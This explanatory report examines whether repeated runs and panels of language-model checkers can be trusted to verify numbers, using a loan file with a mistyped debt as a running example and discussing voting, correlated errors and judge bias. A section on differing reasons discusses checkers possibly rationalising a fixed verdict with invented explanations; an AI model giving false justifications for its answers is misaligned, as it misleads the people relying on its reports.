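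Detecting changes to the model requires records over time. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tests the small language model that Apple builds into its devices. The paper acknowledges that its logs don't include the version of the model or operating system that produced the answers, and that an update may change the model's behaviour. Ten runs in one afternoon usually wouldn't reveal such a change. If a verdict differs from one obtained three months earlier, the lender needs several runs from both dates to tell whether an update or ordinary sampling is responsible.

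### Identical outputs at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, rounding differences that depend on server load can change the output, as they did in the Thinking Machines experiment. According to the company's post, which Willison (2025) quotes, such differences also occur on servers without graphics chips.

Repeated runs can differ in their verdicts as well as their wording. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites earlier work that found differences both in the raw text and in the final answers that software extracted from it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. These are second-hand reports about particular models and tests, so they don't show how often a checker's verdict would change.

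Models appear to have similar amounts of rounding noise, so *Beyond Reproducibility* attributes differences in stability between models mainly to their token probabilities and the length of their replies. If one checker is less stable than another on the same servers, its possible verdicts may be closer in probability or its reasoning traces may be longer.

Someone who runs their own servers can eliminate the rounding differences, but this slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its server software, compared with 61.5% for the original method from Thinking Machines.

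Users of commercial models may be unable to control the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. A user who sets it to zero and gets two different verdicts might blame rounding when the cause is ordinary sampling.

Identical outputs are also poor evidence of certainty. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service example, software that always takes the most probable token would look up the order every time, even though the alternatives had a combined probability of 36%. Under the same rule, a checker that gives "valid" a probability of 51% and "error" 49% would approve the number in every run, unless rounding reversed their order.

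The agreement rate between runs depends on the temperature. Suppose a checker replies only "valid" or "invalid", without a reasoning trace, and returns "valid" 70% of the time at temperature 1. The same underlying scores for the two words would give "valid" 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 60% at temperature 2. The checker has the same information about the result in each case, so an agreement rate means little unless the temperature is known.

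System designers sometimes set a low temperature to keep a model's verdicts stable. *FaVOR* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models to invent and check formulas for trading signals, does this for the model that validates the formulas. A low temperature makes the verdicts more repeatable but isn't evidence that they are right. *FaVOR* reduces variation more by limiting the language model to predicting which market data should move, and in which direction, if a formula measures what it should. Fixed rules then decide whether the formula passes, so the same predictions and data always produce the same verdict.

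### Bias and variance

Repeated runs can show how much a checker's answers vary, but not how far their average is from the correct value. Suppose the bakery's correct default probability is 11%, and two checkers each estimate it five times. Checker A uses the mistyped debt of £48,000, while Checker B uses the correct debt but calculates carelessly.

| | Estimates | Mean | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
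|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 1%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 3% | 2% | 81 | 0.4 | 81.4 |
| Checker B | 7%, 9%, 11%, 13%, 15% | 11% | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Bias is the distance between a checker's mean answer and the right one. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between its individual answers and the right one. If $X$ is the answer in one run, $\mu$ its mean over many runs and $\theta$ the right answer, then

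$$E[(X-\theta)^2] = (\mu-\theta)^2 + E[(X-\mu)^2]$$

This follows from writing $X-\theta$ as $(X-\mu)+(\mu-\theta)$, squaring it and averaging. The cross term disappears because $X-\mu$ averages to zero, which leaves the squared bias and the variance.

Only the squared bias contains $\theta$, so a lender who doesn't know the right answer can calculate the variance but not the bias. That lender would probably prefer checker A, which is much more consistent but has about ten times the mean squared error.

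The same formula works for verdicts if "valid" counts as 1 and "error" as 0. When 7 of 10 runs return "valid" and the right verdict is "error", the mean squared error is 0.7, the sum of a squared bias of 0.49 and a variance of 0.21. If the right verdict is "valid", the mean squared error is 0.3, the sum of a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21. The variance is the same in both cases, so it does not indicate which verdict is right.

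Averaging several runs reduces the variance but leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, confirmed this with OpenAI's o4-mini on graduate-level science questions. They collected 320 answers to each question and averaged the probabilities from up to 32 of them at a time. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging five of checker A's estimates would therefore give about 2% very consistently, with the same bias as a single estimate.

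### Longer reasoning and less stable answers

Small differences between runs have more chances to grow when the reasoning is longer. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 answers per question in most of their tests and measured the share of error due to variance. For each question, they split the answers at the median reasoning length. Variance made up a considerably larger share of the error in the answers with longer reasoning, although accuracy was similar in both groups.

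Raising the models' reasoning budgets improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced the share of error due to variance for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A reasoning trace that happens to be unusually long may still be a sign of an unstable answer.

If two checkers have the same total error, averaging repeated runs will help the one whose error includes more variance. Longer traces could therefore make a single verdict less repeatable and voting over several verdicts more useful. This is an inference, because Hägele and colleagues tested averaging only on o4-mini and didn't compare long traces with short ones.

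In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall, but on easy questions a greater share of their remaining errors was consistent across runs. Repeating an easy check may therefore expose fewer of a large model's mistakes. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose with model size, but this trend was noisy.

Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, measured the stability of ten models' answers by asking each survey question five times. The questions covered subjects such as free speech and surrogacy, and the similarity of the answers was scored from 0 to 1. Telling the models to reason before answering lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.04 in nine of the ten. Asking them to reconsider their answers usually lowered it further. Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 0.92 when it answered directly to 0.82 when it was asked to reconsider.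 Kour and colleagues suggest that reasoning may bring up conflicting considerations, or that different lines of reasoning lead to different answers.

These declines are mostly small, and the models are old. Opinion questions also have no right answer, so the study can't show whether the less stable answers were worse. A checker that reasons about a sum may become more stable because it reaches the right total more often.

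### Majority voting when runs err independently

With several verdicts on the same number, the obvious rule is to accept the most common one. Suppose each run is right with probability 0.8, regardless of what happens in the others. Out of three runs, all three are right with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.384$. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. In general, for an odd number of runs $n$ that are each right with probability $q$, the majority is right with probability

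$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

| Each run is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Majority voting amplifies whichever verdict is more likely, so if a checker gets an item right less than half the time, adding runs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The table's figures also depend on errors being independent between runs, but runs of the same model on the same file can repeat the same mistake.

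If runs were independent, voting could greatly reduce false alarms. In the first section's example of 1,000 signals, the better checker had 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, and only about 30% of its flags were correct. If a signal were flagged only when at least three of five runs flagged it, recall would rise to 94.2% and the false alarm rate would fall to 0.9%. The checker would then flag about 47 wrong signals and 8 right ones, so 85% of its flags would be correct. If one run's flag were enough, the checker would catch almost every wrong signal but also flag about 389 right ones.

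Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested voting by checkers on a mathematics problem. GPT-4o-mini answered the problem correctly almost every time, but it gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 attempts after a scripted reply insisted on a particular wrong answer. Separate runs of GPT-4o-mini then received the problem with the final answer and voted on whether to approve that answer. If too few approved, the system generated a new answer and held another vote.

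A single run of this checker was mediocre. It approved 20.6% of the wrong answers (a recall of about 79%) and 72.9% of the right ones (a false alarm rate of 27%). At these rates, one approval would reduce the chance that an answer is wrong from 62% to about 32%. With six checkers voting, 15.6% of the 1,000 answers that the system accepted were wrong. Each accepted answer cost about 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

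Watts and Sokol treated the checkers as independent and predicted a failure rate of 15.5%, which is very close to the observed rate. However, they state that the system needed at least four approvals out of six to accept an answer, and under that rule their formula predicts about 4%. Both the published prediction and the share of answers accepted match a rule of three approvals, so the experiment probably used three.

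The test used a single problem, so the close match doesn't show that checkers err independently on other problems. Watts and Sokol also estimate that voting could reduce failures to one in a trillion at about 50 times the cost of an unchecked answer. A more cautious estimate, which allows some wrong answers to be easier to approve than others, is about 109 times the cost. An experiment with 1,000 answers can't test a failure rate that low. The estimate also holds only if some right answer has a higher approval rate than every wrong one. Watts and Sokol recommend that anyone with a high-stakes application test the method on their own task.

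### Agreement as a guide to accuracy

Voting chooses a verdict, and the degree of agreement might also show how far to trust it. Wang, Wei and colleagues published a voting method called self-consistency in 2023. A model writes several reasoning traces for the same question, and the software takes the most common final answer. Researchers later used agreement as a measure of confidence. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect answers that a model had made up.

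Agreement between runs is more informative when there are many ways to be wrong. If three runs add a long column of figures and two get the same ten-digit total, that total is probably right, because independent slips rarely produce the same number. But two runs that miss an error in a number always agree, because "valid" is the only wrong verdict they can give. So a lender can learn more by asking each run to estimate the default probability than by asking only for "valid" or "error".

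Asking the model how confident it is would take less computation than repeated runs, but Pandey and colleagues found this nearly useless for Apple's model. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, although most of its answers were wrong. They compared signals of correctness using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A signal that contains no information has an AUROC of 0.5.

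| Signal | Factual questions | School mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Length of the reply | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Agreement was clearly the best signal, but acting on it left most questions unanswered. Pandey and colleagues had the system withhold its answer when the five runs disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, this rule raised the share of correct answers among those it gave from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the system answered only 28.2% of the questions. It got 24 right out of 29, compared with 44 out of 103 without the rule. The rule removed most of the wrong answers and almost half of the right ones, and about one in six of the remaining answers was still wrong.

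The results on questions with a false premise need similar caution. The rule cut the share of these questions that the model answered confidently from 75% to 2.6%. But it also withheld nearly three quarters of the answers to ordinary questions, so it would withhold many answers to false-premise questions anyway. The model has only about 3 billion parameters, so neither its accuracy nor its constant confidence is typical of the strongest current models.

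The value of agreement also varies by task. Bottman and colleagues compared the self-consistency of 12 models with their accuracy on four sets of two-step questions, such as who was First Lady when the Second World War ended. On two of the sets, the more self-consistent models were also much more accurate, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.87. On the other two, the correlation was only about 0.45, which could easily be chance with 12 models.

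They propose instead that the model answer the whole question directly, then answer it again one step at a time. Agreement between the two answers correlated with accuracy at 0.86 or more on all four sets, and the method needed three calls to the model instead of ten. For the bakery, a lender could ask for the default probability directly, then ask for the debt in the loan file and put it into the formula. For most of the models in the study, people had already divided the questions into steps, and the method is less convenient when nobody has done that.

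An engineer reported a far stronger relationship between the stability of repeated answers and their accuracy in an online investigation of 640 questions. Half of the questions asked four models for the total playing time in a season of one of eight sports leagues, which takes some research and a calculation to work out. Each model answered five times per league, and the engineer ran the whole exercise twice. The engineer used separate sessions with the models' memory switched off, because leaving it on had made the answers artificially consistent. The stability of the five answers predicted their accuracy almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.995$), whereas stated confidence had almost no relationship with accuracy ($R^2 = 0.02$).

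That last figure describes 52 points, each the average accuracy of five answers, so it doesn't show how well stability predicts whether a single answer is right. The engineer defined accuracy as 1 minus the relative error, and stability as 1 minus the standard deviation divided by the mean. When most of the five answers are right, one bad answer lowers both measures, so part of the correlation comes from how they are defined. Suppose the right total is 1,000 hours and four answers are exact. If the fifth is 700, average accuracy is 94% and stability is about 86%. If it is 400, they fall to 88% and about 70%. But if all five answers were 700, stability would be 100% and accuracy 70%.

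The engineer also removed 12 of the original 64 points, which raised $R^2$ from 0.94 to 0.995. The engineer chose them using the other 320 questions, which asked for the winning score in a league's final with web search off. If the model declined to answer, the engineer dropped the point, on the theory that the model's training data didn't cover that league. A trend line from the first half of the data predicted accuracy in the second half to within 3.6 percentage points, but both halves used the same eight leagues and therefore the same eight right answers. Because 93% of the answers about playing time were more than 90% accurate, a few bad ones strongly influenced the result. The engineer fairly describes the work as exploratory and as a source of hypotheses.

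The five points farthest from the trend all came from the two leagues with the least information online, and in four of them the answers were more consistent than accurate. In some of these cases, the model hadn't found out how many games the season had and kept guessing too high. Dropping leagues that a model's training data doesn't cover would exclude many of these cases. A lender can't use that filter for private loan files, because no model's training data should contain them.

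## When every run agrees on the wrong verdict

A lender runs the bakery's checker five times and gets "valid" every time. The argument for trusting that verdict goes like this:

1. All five runs returned "valid".
2. The checker is right more often than it is wrong.
3. The runs make their mistakes independently, so a mistake in one run doesn't make a mistake in the next any more likely.
4. Five independent mistakes would be a rare coincidence, so the 2% is probably right.

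Neither agreement between the runs nor a test showing that the checker is usually right on files with known answers gives the lender evidence that the runs' errors are independent. Fresh sessions stop one run's text from influencing the next, but every run still uses the same model, prompt and loan file. If something in the file leads the model to accept the mistyped debt once, the model will probably accept it again.

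### How a few hard items defeat the vote

Suppose two checkers each return the wrong verdict in 14% of their runs. The first has a 14% chance of error on every item. The second has a 5% chance on nine items out of ten and a 95% chance on the tenth. The table compares them when each checks every item five times.

| | 14% chance of error on every item | 5% on most items, 95% on a tenth |
|---|---|---|
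| A single run is wrong | 14% | 14% |
| All five runs agree | 47% | 77% |
| The majority is wrong | 2.2% | 10.1% |
| A unanimous verdict is wrong | 0.01% | 10% |

The last figure for the checker with hard items comes from

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05^5 + 0.1 \times 0.95^5}{0.05^5 + 0.95^5} \approx 0.10$$

The hard items produce unanimous verdicts exactly as often as the easy ones, so unanimity can't be used to tell them apart. A lender who looked only at agreement would prefer this checker because its runs agree more often.

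More runs don't help. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of votes grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a single vote is more likely to be wrong than right. In the example, that share is 10%. If the checker were right more than half the time on every item, the majority's error rate would approach zero, and shared errors would only slow this down. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two signals that take little compute, the agreement between a model's answers and the uncertainty in its token probabilities, and found that neither could identify which science problems the model should vote on.

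### Errors found always, sometimes and never

The spreadsheet test by Ribes and colleagues shows a similar pattern. When each workbook held one error, Claude found 64 of the 72 errors in at least one of its three rounds and missed the other 8 in all three. The result was the same in every round for 59 errors, which were those 8 and 51 that Claude found every time. Claude found 58 errors in at least two rounds, so of the remaining 13, it found 7 in two rounds and 6 in only one.

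These counts imply an average recall of 80% per round. The table compares them with the counts expected if every error had the same 80% chance of detection in each round.

| Rounds that found the error | Actual errors | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 51 | 37 |
| Two | 7 | 28 |
| One | 6 | 7 |
| None | 8 | 0.6 |

A user could have a person review every item on which the rounds disagree. That would recover 6 of the 14 errors that a majority vote misses, but it would still miss the 8 that no round flagged. The person would also have to review any correct cells that only some rounds flagged.

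"Never found" here means not found in three rounds. An error with a 30% chance of detection in each round would be missed in all three about a third of the time, so a fourth round might catch some of the eight. But all eight were in valid formulas that returned believable numbers, so there is little reason to expect more rounds to find many of them.

Repeating the check still helps somewhat. Suppose 5% of a source system's numbers are wrong, and the checker never flags a correct number but misses errors at the rates in this test. A number approved once then has about a 1.0% chance of being wrong, and a number approved three times has about a 0.6% chance. If every error were equally likely to be missed and the rounds were independent, the chance after three approvals would be 0.04%.

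### Effective sample size

Statisticians measure the cost of shared errors with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would carry as much information as the actual ones. Score each run 1 if its verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of two runs on the same item. The variance of the average of $n$ scores is then $1+(n-1)\rho$ times what it would be with independent runs, so

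$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Five runs count as five independent runs when $\rho$ is 0 and as only one when $\rho$ is 1. No number of runs can count as more than $1/\rho$ independent ones. For the checker with hard items, $\rho$ is about 0.61, so five runs count as about 1.5 and a thousand would count as less than 1.7. In the spreadsheet test, the counts imply a correlation of about 0.62, so the three rounds count as about 1.3.

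The stroke-model audit by Liu and Yang is the extreme case. Astra's three runs on each flawed model always agreed about the planted flaw, so the correlation was 1 and each set of three runs counts as 3 / (1 + 2 × 1) = 1 independent run. Treating all 72 runs as independent would have raised the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate from 80% to 88%.

That correlation depends on a single flaw. Astra missed only three times, in all three of its runs on one model, so repeating the check there did not reveal the error. If the misses had fallen on runs at random, the chance of all three landing on the same model would have been about 1 in 2,500. The shared error is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but one flaw isn't enough to show how common such errors are.

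### Mistakes that one model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives every time. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if it was the model's most probable answer and 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning. They tested nine models of different sizes on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

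They also tested whether semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary, could separate right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied between runs, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The low scores are to be expected, because self-consistent errors are defined as those that don't vary. The more useful result is that the other detection methods, including one trained on the model's internal states, also did worse on these errors.

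Reasoning before answering can make a model's remaining mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing its weights. Each version answered 1,171 problems eight times, and Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Switching reasoning on raised this rate in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 30% to 49% on a set of mathematics problems and from 59% to 77% on ten-option exam questions.

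This weakens the case for asking a checker to estimate a number instead of returning "valid" or "error", because a reasoning model's wrong estimates may match more often. Reasoning also prevented many mistakes. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. For majority voting, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Althoubi also cites an audit by Ding (2026) of GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions. When more than 80% of the model's answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. Students collected the data without recording the exact model version, so the figure is approximate.

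Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer without influencing each other. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's bias towards each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those biases. For five open models, the simulation reproduced practically all of the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. Most of the agreement therefore arises as in the example with hard items, where each run is a separate draw but the item makes the wrong verdict likely. The researchers describe agreement as "graded evidence, not certification". Their method doesn't show why a model is biased towards a particular wrong answer.

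Repeated runs can all make the same specific mistake. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), three runs of Gemini often misread a video in the same way, for example by counting one person twice because they appeared in two shots. Taking the majority answer from the three runs scored 77.4%, slightly below the 78.5% for a single ordinary call. Similarly, a checker could count a cost twice in every run because it appears on two sheets.

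### Mistakes that different models share

Using several models helps less when they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority choice of 100 people was treated as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

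All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine chose the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time, while independent errors would have made it right 99.99% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although nobody could have been sure in advance which model would be best. People often disagreed about how to label these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible answers, though there is usually less room for such disagreement about a number in a spreadsheet.

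Stronger models can share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two replies was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent models. Five small open models, each used with two kinds of prompt, were much less accurate, but their errors had a correlation of only about 0.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared hundreds of models, also found that more accurate models tend to agree more when both are wrong.

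The strong models' errors had almost no correlation with the small models' errors (0.07), so a mixed panel of eleven counted as 3.8 independent judges, the most of any panel. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok (93.3%). Weak judges can add independence without adding accuracy, and Hossain and colleagues warn that the number of independent judges (the effective sample size) doesn't predict a vote's accuracy.

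Panels can still be worthwhile. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt outperformed each of its members, even though it counted as only 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a model from a new family added more than a new prompt. How the votes are combined seems to matter less. In Kohli's test, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

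### The same wrong mass from four vendors

These studies used questions with few possible answers, so some wrong answers were bound to match by chance. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) found matching errors in measured quantities, where a coincidence is much less likely. They gave language-model agents descriptions and measurements of devices and asked for simulation models in Modelica, a language for describing physical systems. The agents had to work out quantities such as a moving part's mass by fitting their simulations to the measurements.

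Eight runs with models from four vendors got the mass of a sled on a spring wrong by between 2.47% and 2.64%. Two of these runs agreed to four significant figures, although one used a model with 27.8 billion parameters and the other a model with 1.6 trillion. A client who got the same four digits from two suppliers would have taken that as strong confirmation. On a simpler device, a weight on a spring with a damper, eight runs with three models all put the mass about 1.05% too low.

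A step that all 16 runs shared caused the error. The force on the device changed in sudden jumps, and the measurements recorded it at intervals. The agents connected the recorded points with straight lines, which turned each jump into a short ramp and delayed it. With the force distorted this way, the best-fitting mass is close to the wrong value they reported. None of the 38 successful runs on these two devices connected the points with straight lines, while 17 of the 22 runs that delivered a poor fit did.

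Repeating the calculation with another model provides little independent evidence if both models prepare the data in the same way. For example, if both treat a yearly interest rate as monthly, their results will agree but be wrong.

The agents had evidence that something was wrong. The task gave the noise level of the measurements, and on the simpler device the fitted simulations differed from the data by 1.86 times that level. Frochte and Schmidt repeated some of the failed tasks, this time stating that the difference should be at most about 1.4 times the noise level. With this limit, 13 of 24 runs succeeded, compared with none of nine without it. The researchers had chosen combinations of task and model that usually failed, so 13 of 24 isn't a general success rate. Some runs with the limit still arrived at the wrong mass, but their reports stated that the difference exceeded the limit.

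### Different reasons for the same verdict

Runs that agree on a verdict can give different reasons for it. Suppose all five runs approve the bakery's 2% despite the two conflicting debt figures. One run's explanation is that the lower figure leaves out secured loans, another's is that the bakery has repaid most of the debt, and a third's is that the figure in the file is a typing error. The other two runs could each give yet another reason.

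Even a lender who doesn't know the right debt can tell from the conflicting reasons that some of the explanations are false. The checker may be rationalising, since its verdict stays the same whichever reason it gives. But it might also give a high probability to there being some innocent explanation for the difference, just as a doctor can be confident that a fever comes from a virus without knowing which one. Its verdict would then rest on a general expectation, which none of the five explanations mentions.

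Differences between the runs' stated reasons are weaker evidence of rationalisation when the reasons don't conflict. If a file contains a wrong debt, a wrong interest rate and a wrong date, three runs could each return "error" and cite a different mistake, and all three would be right. Consistent reasons don't rule out rationalisation, because a model can produce the same irrelevant justification every time.

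The studies of repeated runs described so far don't test whether varying reasons predict a wrong unanimous verdict. The film comparison by Arcuschin and colleagues comes close, since Claude kept answering "yes" and gave different release dates to support that answer, but it is one example. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines answers that stay the same while a single reasoning trace continues. It argues that this stability doesn't corroborate the answer, because each later point in the trace shares most of its history with the earlier ones. It doesn't compare the reasons given in separate runs.

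A direct test would use loan files whose correct answers are known and on which every run returns "valid". A lender could treat conflicting reasons as a warning if they are much more common when the number is wrong than when it is right, but not if they are equally common in both cases. For a single file, the lender can add a statement that rules out the reason given, such as confirmation that the bakery has no secured loans. If the runs still return "valid" but give other reasons, there is a much stronger case that the reasons are rationalisations.

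### Exposing a shared error

A second model is most useful when it doesn't share the first model's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They also trained a small classifier on a second model's internal states as it processed the first model's answer, which improved the detection of self-consistent errors. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.879 with the large Llama model and to 0.869 with a large Qwen model. The second model's size seems to have mattered more than its family.

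The second model can also be wrong when the first is right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts rescues, where a new answer corrects the majority, separately from regressions, where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Letting another model override the vote could improve a weaker model's results, but the comparisons didn't establish any advantage over using the more accurate model alone. Sending disagreements between models to a person may be better than letting one model overrule the other.

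Having a model check its own numbers is a poor alternative. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something, such as an example of a medical concept, and then judge whether it was right. The models that agreed more with their own output also repeated more clinical mistakes from a set that doctors had confirmed. This correlation across ten models doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it counts against choosing a checker for its agreement with itself.

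Changing the input can reveal that a verdict depends on something irrelevant. In Ding's audit, shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement had come from the position of the options. A lender could reorder the sheets of a workbook or ask "too high?" instead of "too low?". If the verdict changes, it is clearly unreliable. But reordering the sheets doesn't correct a mistyped debt, so a verdict that stays the same may still be wrong.

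Hiding the signal while the checker derives its own value should prevent anchoring. The lender would provide the loan file and the formula, but not the 2% or the £48,000 the program had used, and ordinary code would then compare the checker's result with the program's. If the checker uses the debt in the file, it should get 11%, and the difference would expose the error. None of the studies discussed so far directly compares hidden and displayed signals in numerical checks. Deriving a value independently also doesn't always prevent errors, since agents in the sled example that derived the mass themselves still arrived at the same wrong figure.

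Checking a model against a rule that must hold for any data can expose an error that agreement between runs and a good fit would not reveal. One agent in the Modelica study delivered a model of an electric drive that matched the measurements almost perfectly, including those from five experiments the agent had never seen. In the simulation, the motor took in 32.9 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kJ of mechanical energy, which is impossible. The agent had fitted two separate values for what is physically a single constant, and other errors in the model compensated for the difference. More measurements of the same kind could not have revealed this, but comparing the power going in with the power coming out revealed it immediately. Accounting identities can also expose errors in some financial models, but only internal ones.

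By planting errors, a tester can know when a unanimous verdict is wrong and measure the share of errors that every run misses. In the spreadsheet test, all runs missed the same 8 of 72 errors, or 11%. The 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from about 6% to 20%, and applies only to errors like the planted ones. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

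### A panel that agreed in marking down correct answers

Sometimes the right answer doesn't exist yet, as when an investment fund may have to judge the reasoning of its AI agents months or years before the returns are known. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which conclusions a panel of language-model judges can support in the meantime. In its test, four AI agents made 1,000 trading decisions on cryptocurrency price data and explained each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on six criteria.

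The rules allow a headline result only if the judges' agreement, corrected for chance, is at least 0.4. Agreement was 0.72 overall but only 0.20 on one criterion, awareness of constraints such as cash limits, so the researchers reported no conclusions about that criterion. When they removed each judge in turn, Claude's explanations always ranked first, even without Claude as a judge, but removing Claude changed the order of the other three agents. A fourth judge found no significant difference between the two agents whose order was in dispute, so the researchers reported second to fourth place as a tie.

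They also planted 50 explanations that were long, confident and wrong, and 50 that were correct but very short. The agents' ordinary explanations averaged 4.35 points, the wrong ones 1.44 and the short, correct ones only 1.54. The judges may have penalised brevity itself or the failure to address every criterion, and the test can't show which.

The panel as a whole had this bias, so neither the agreement score nor removing single judges revealed it. Repeated scoring didn't reveal it either, and Claude's three scores for each explanation were nearly identical. Only planted explanations of known quality revealed the bias. Gemini's explanations were the most vulnerable to it, since 84% of them were about as short as the planted ones. Chang and colleagues don't claim that the scores measure investment skill, and they note that the explanations may be rationalisations written after the decision.

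### Letting code combine the ratings

Some systems limit what a shared mistake can do by taking the final calculation away from the model. In the venture fund's system described by Tang and Carson, the model rates a start-up from 0 to 100 in six categories, and code computes the weighted average. The code also caps the four factual categories, such as market size and finances, unless an outside source supports them. For an early-stage company the cap is 78. The founders have a weight of 2, the company's vision 1 and the factual categories 6 in total, so without any outside support the highest possible score is

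$$\frac{2 \times 100 + 1 \times 100 + 6 \times 78}{9} \approx 85.3$$

Even if the model gave a pitch deck 100 in every category in every run, the cap would hold the result to 85.3. But the model also judges whether an outside source supports a category, and if it wrongly finds support every time, the cap never applies. Tang and Carson tested the cap separately and found that it added little to the system's accuracy. The reviewing call that can lower a score uses the same model, so it may repeat the first call's mistakes.

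The rule works best when code can check the evidence without using the model. For the bakery, a short script could compare the debt in the loan file with the debt the lender's program used and block approval when they differ, no matter how many runs of the checker return "valid".
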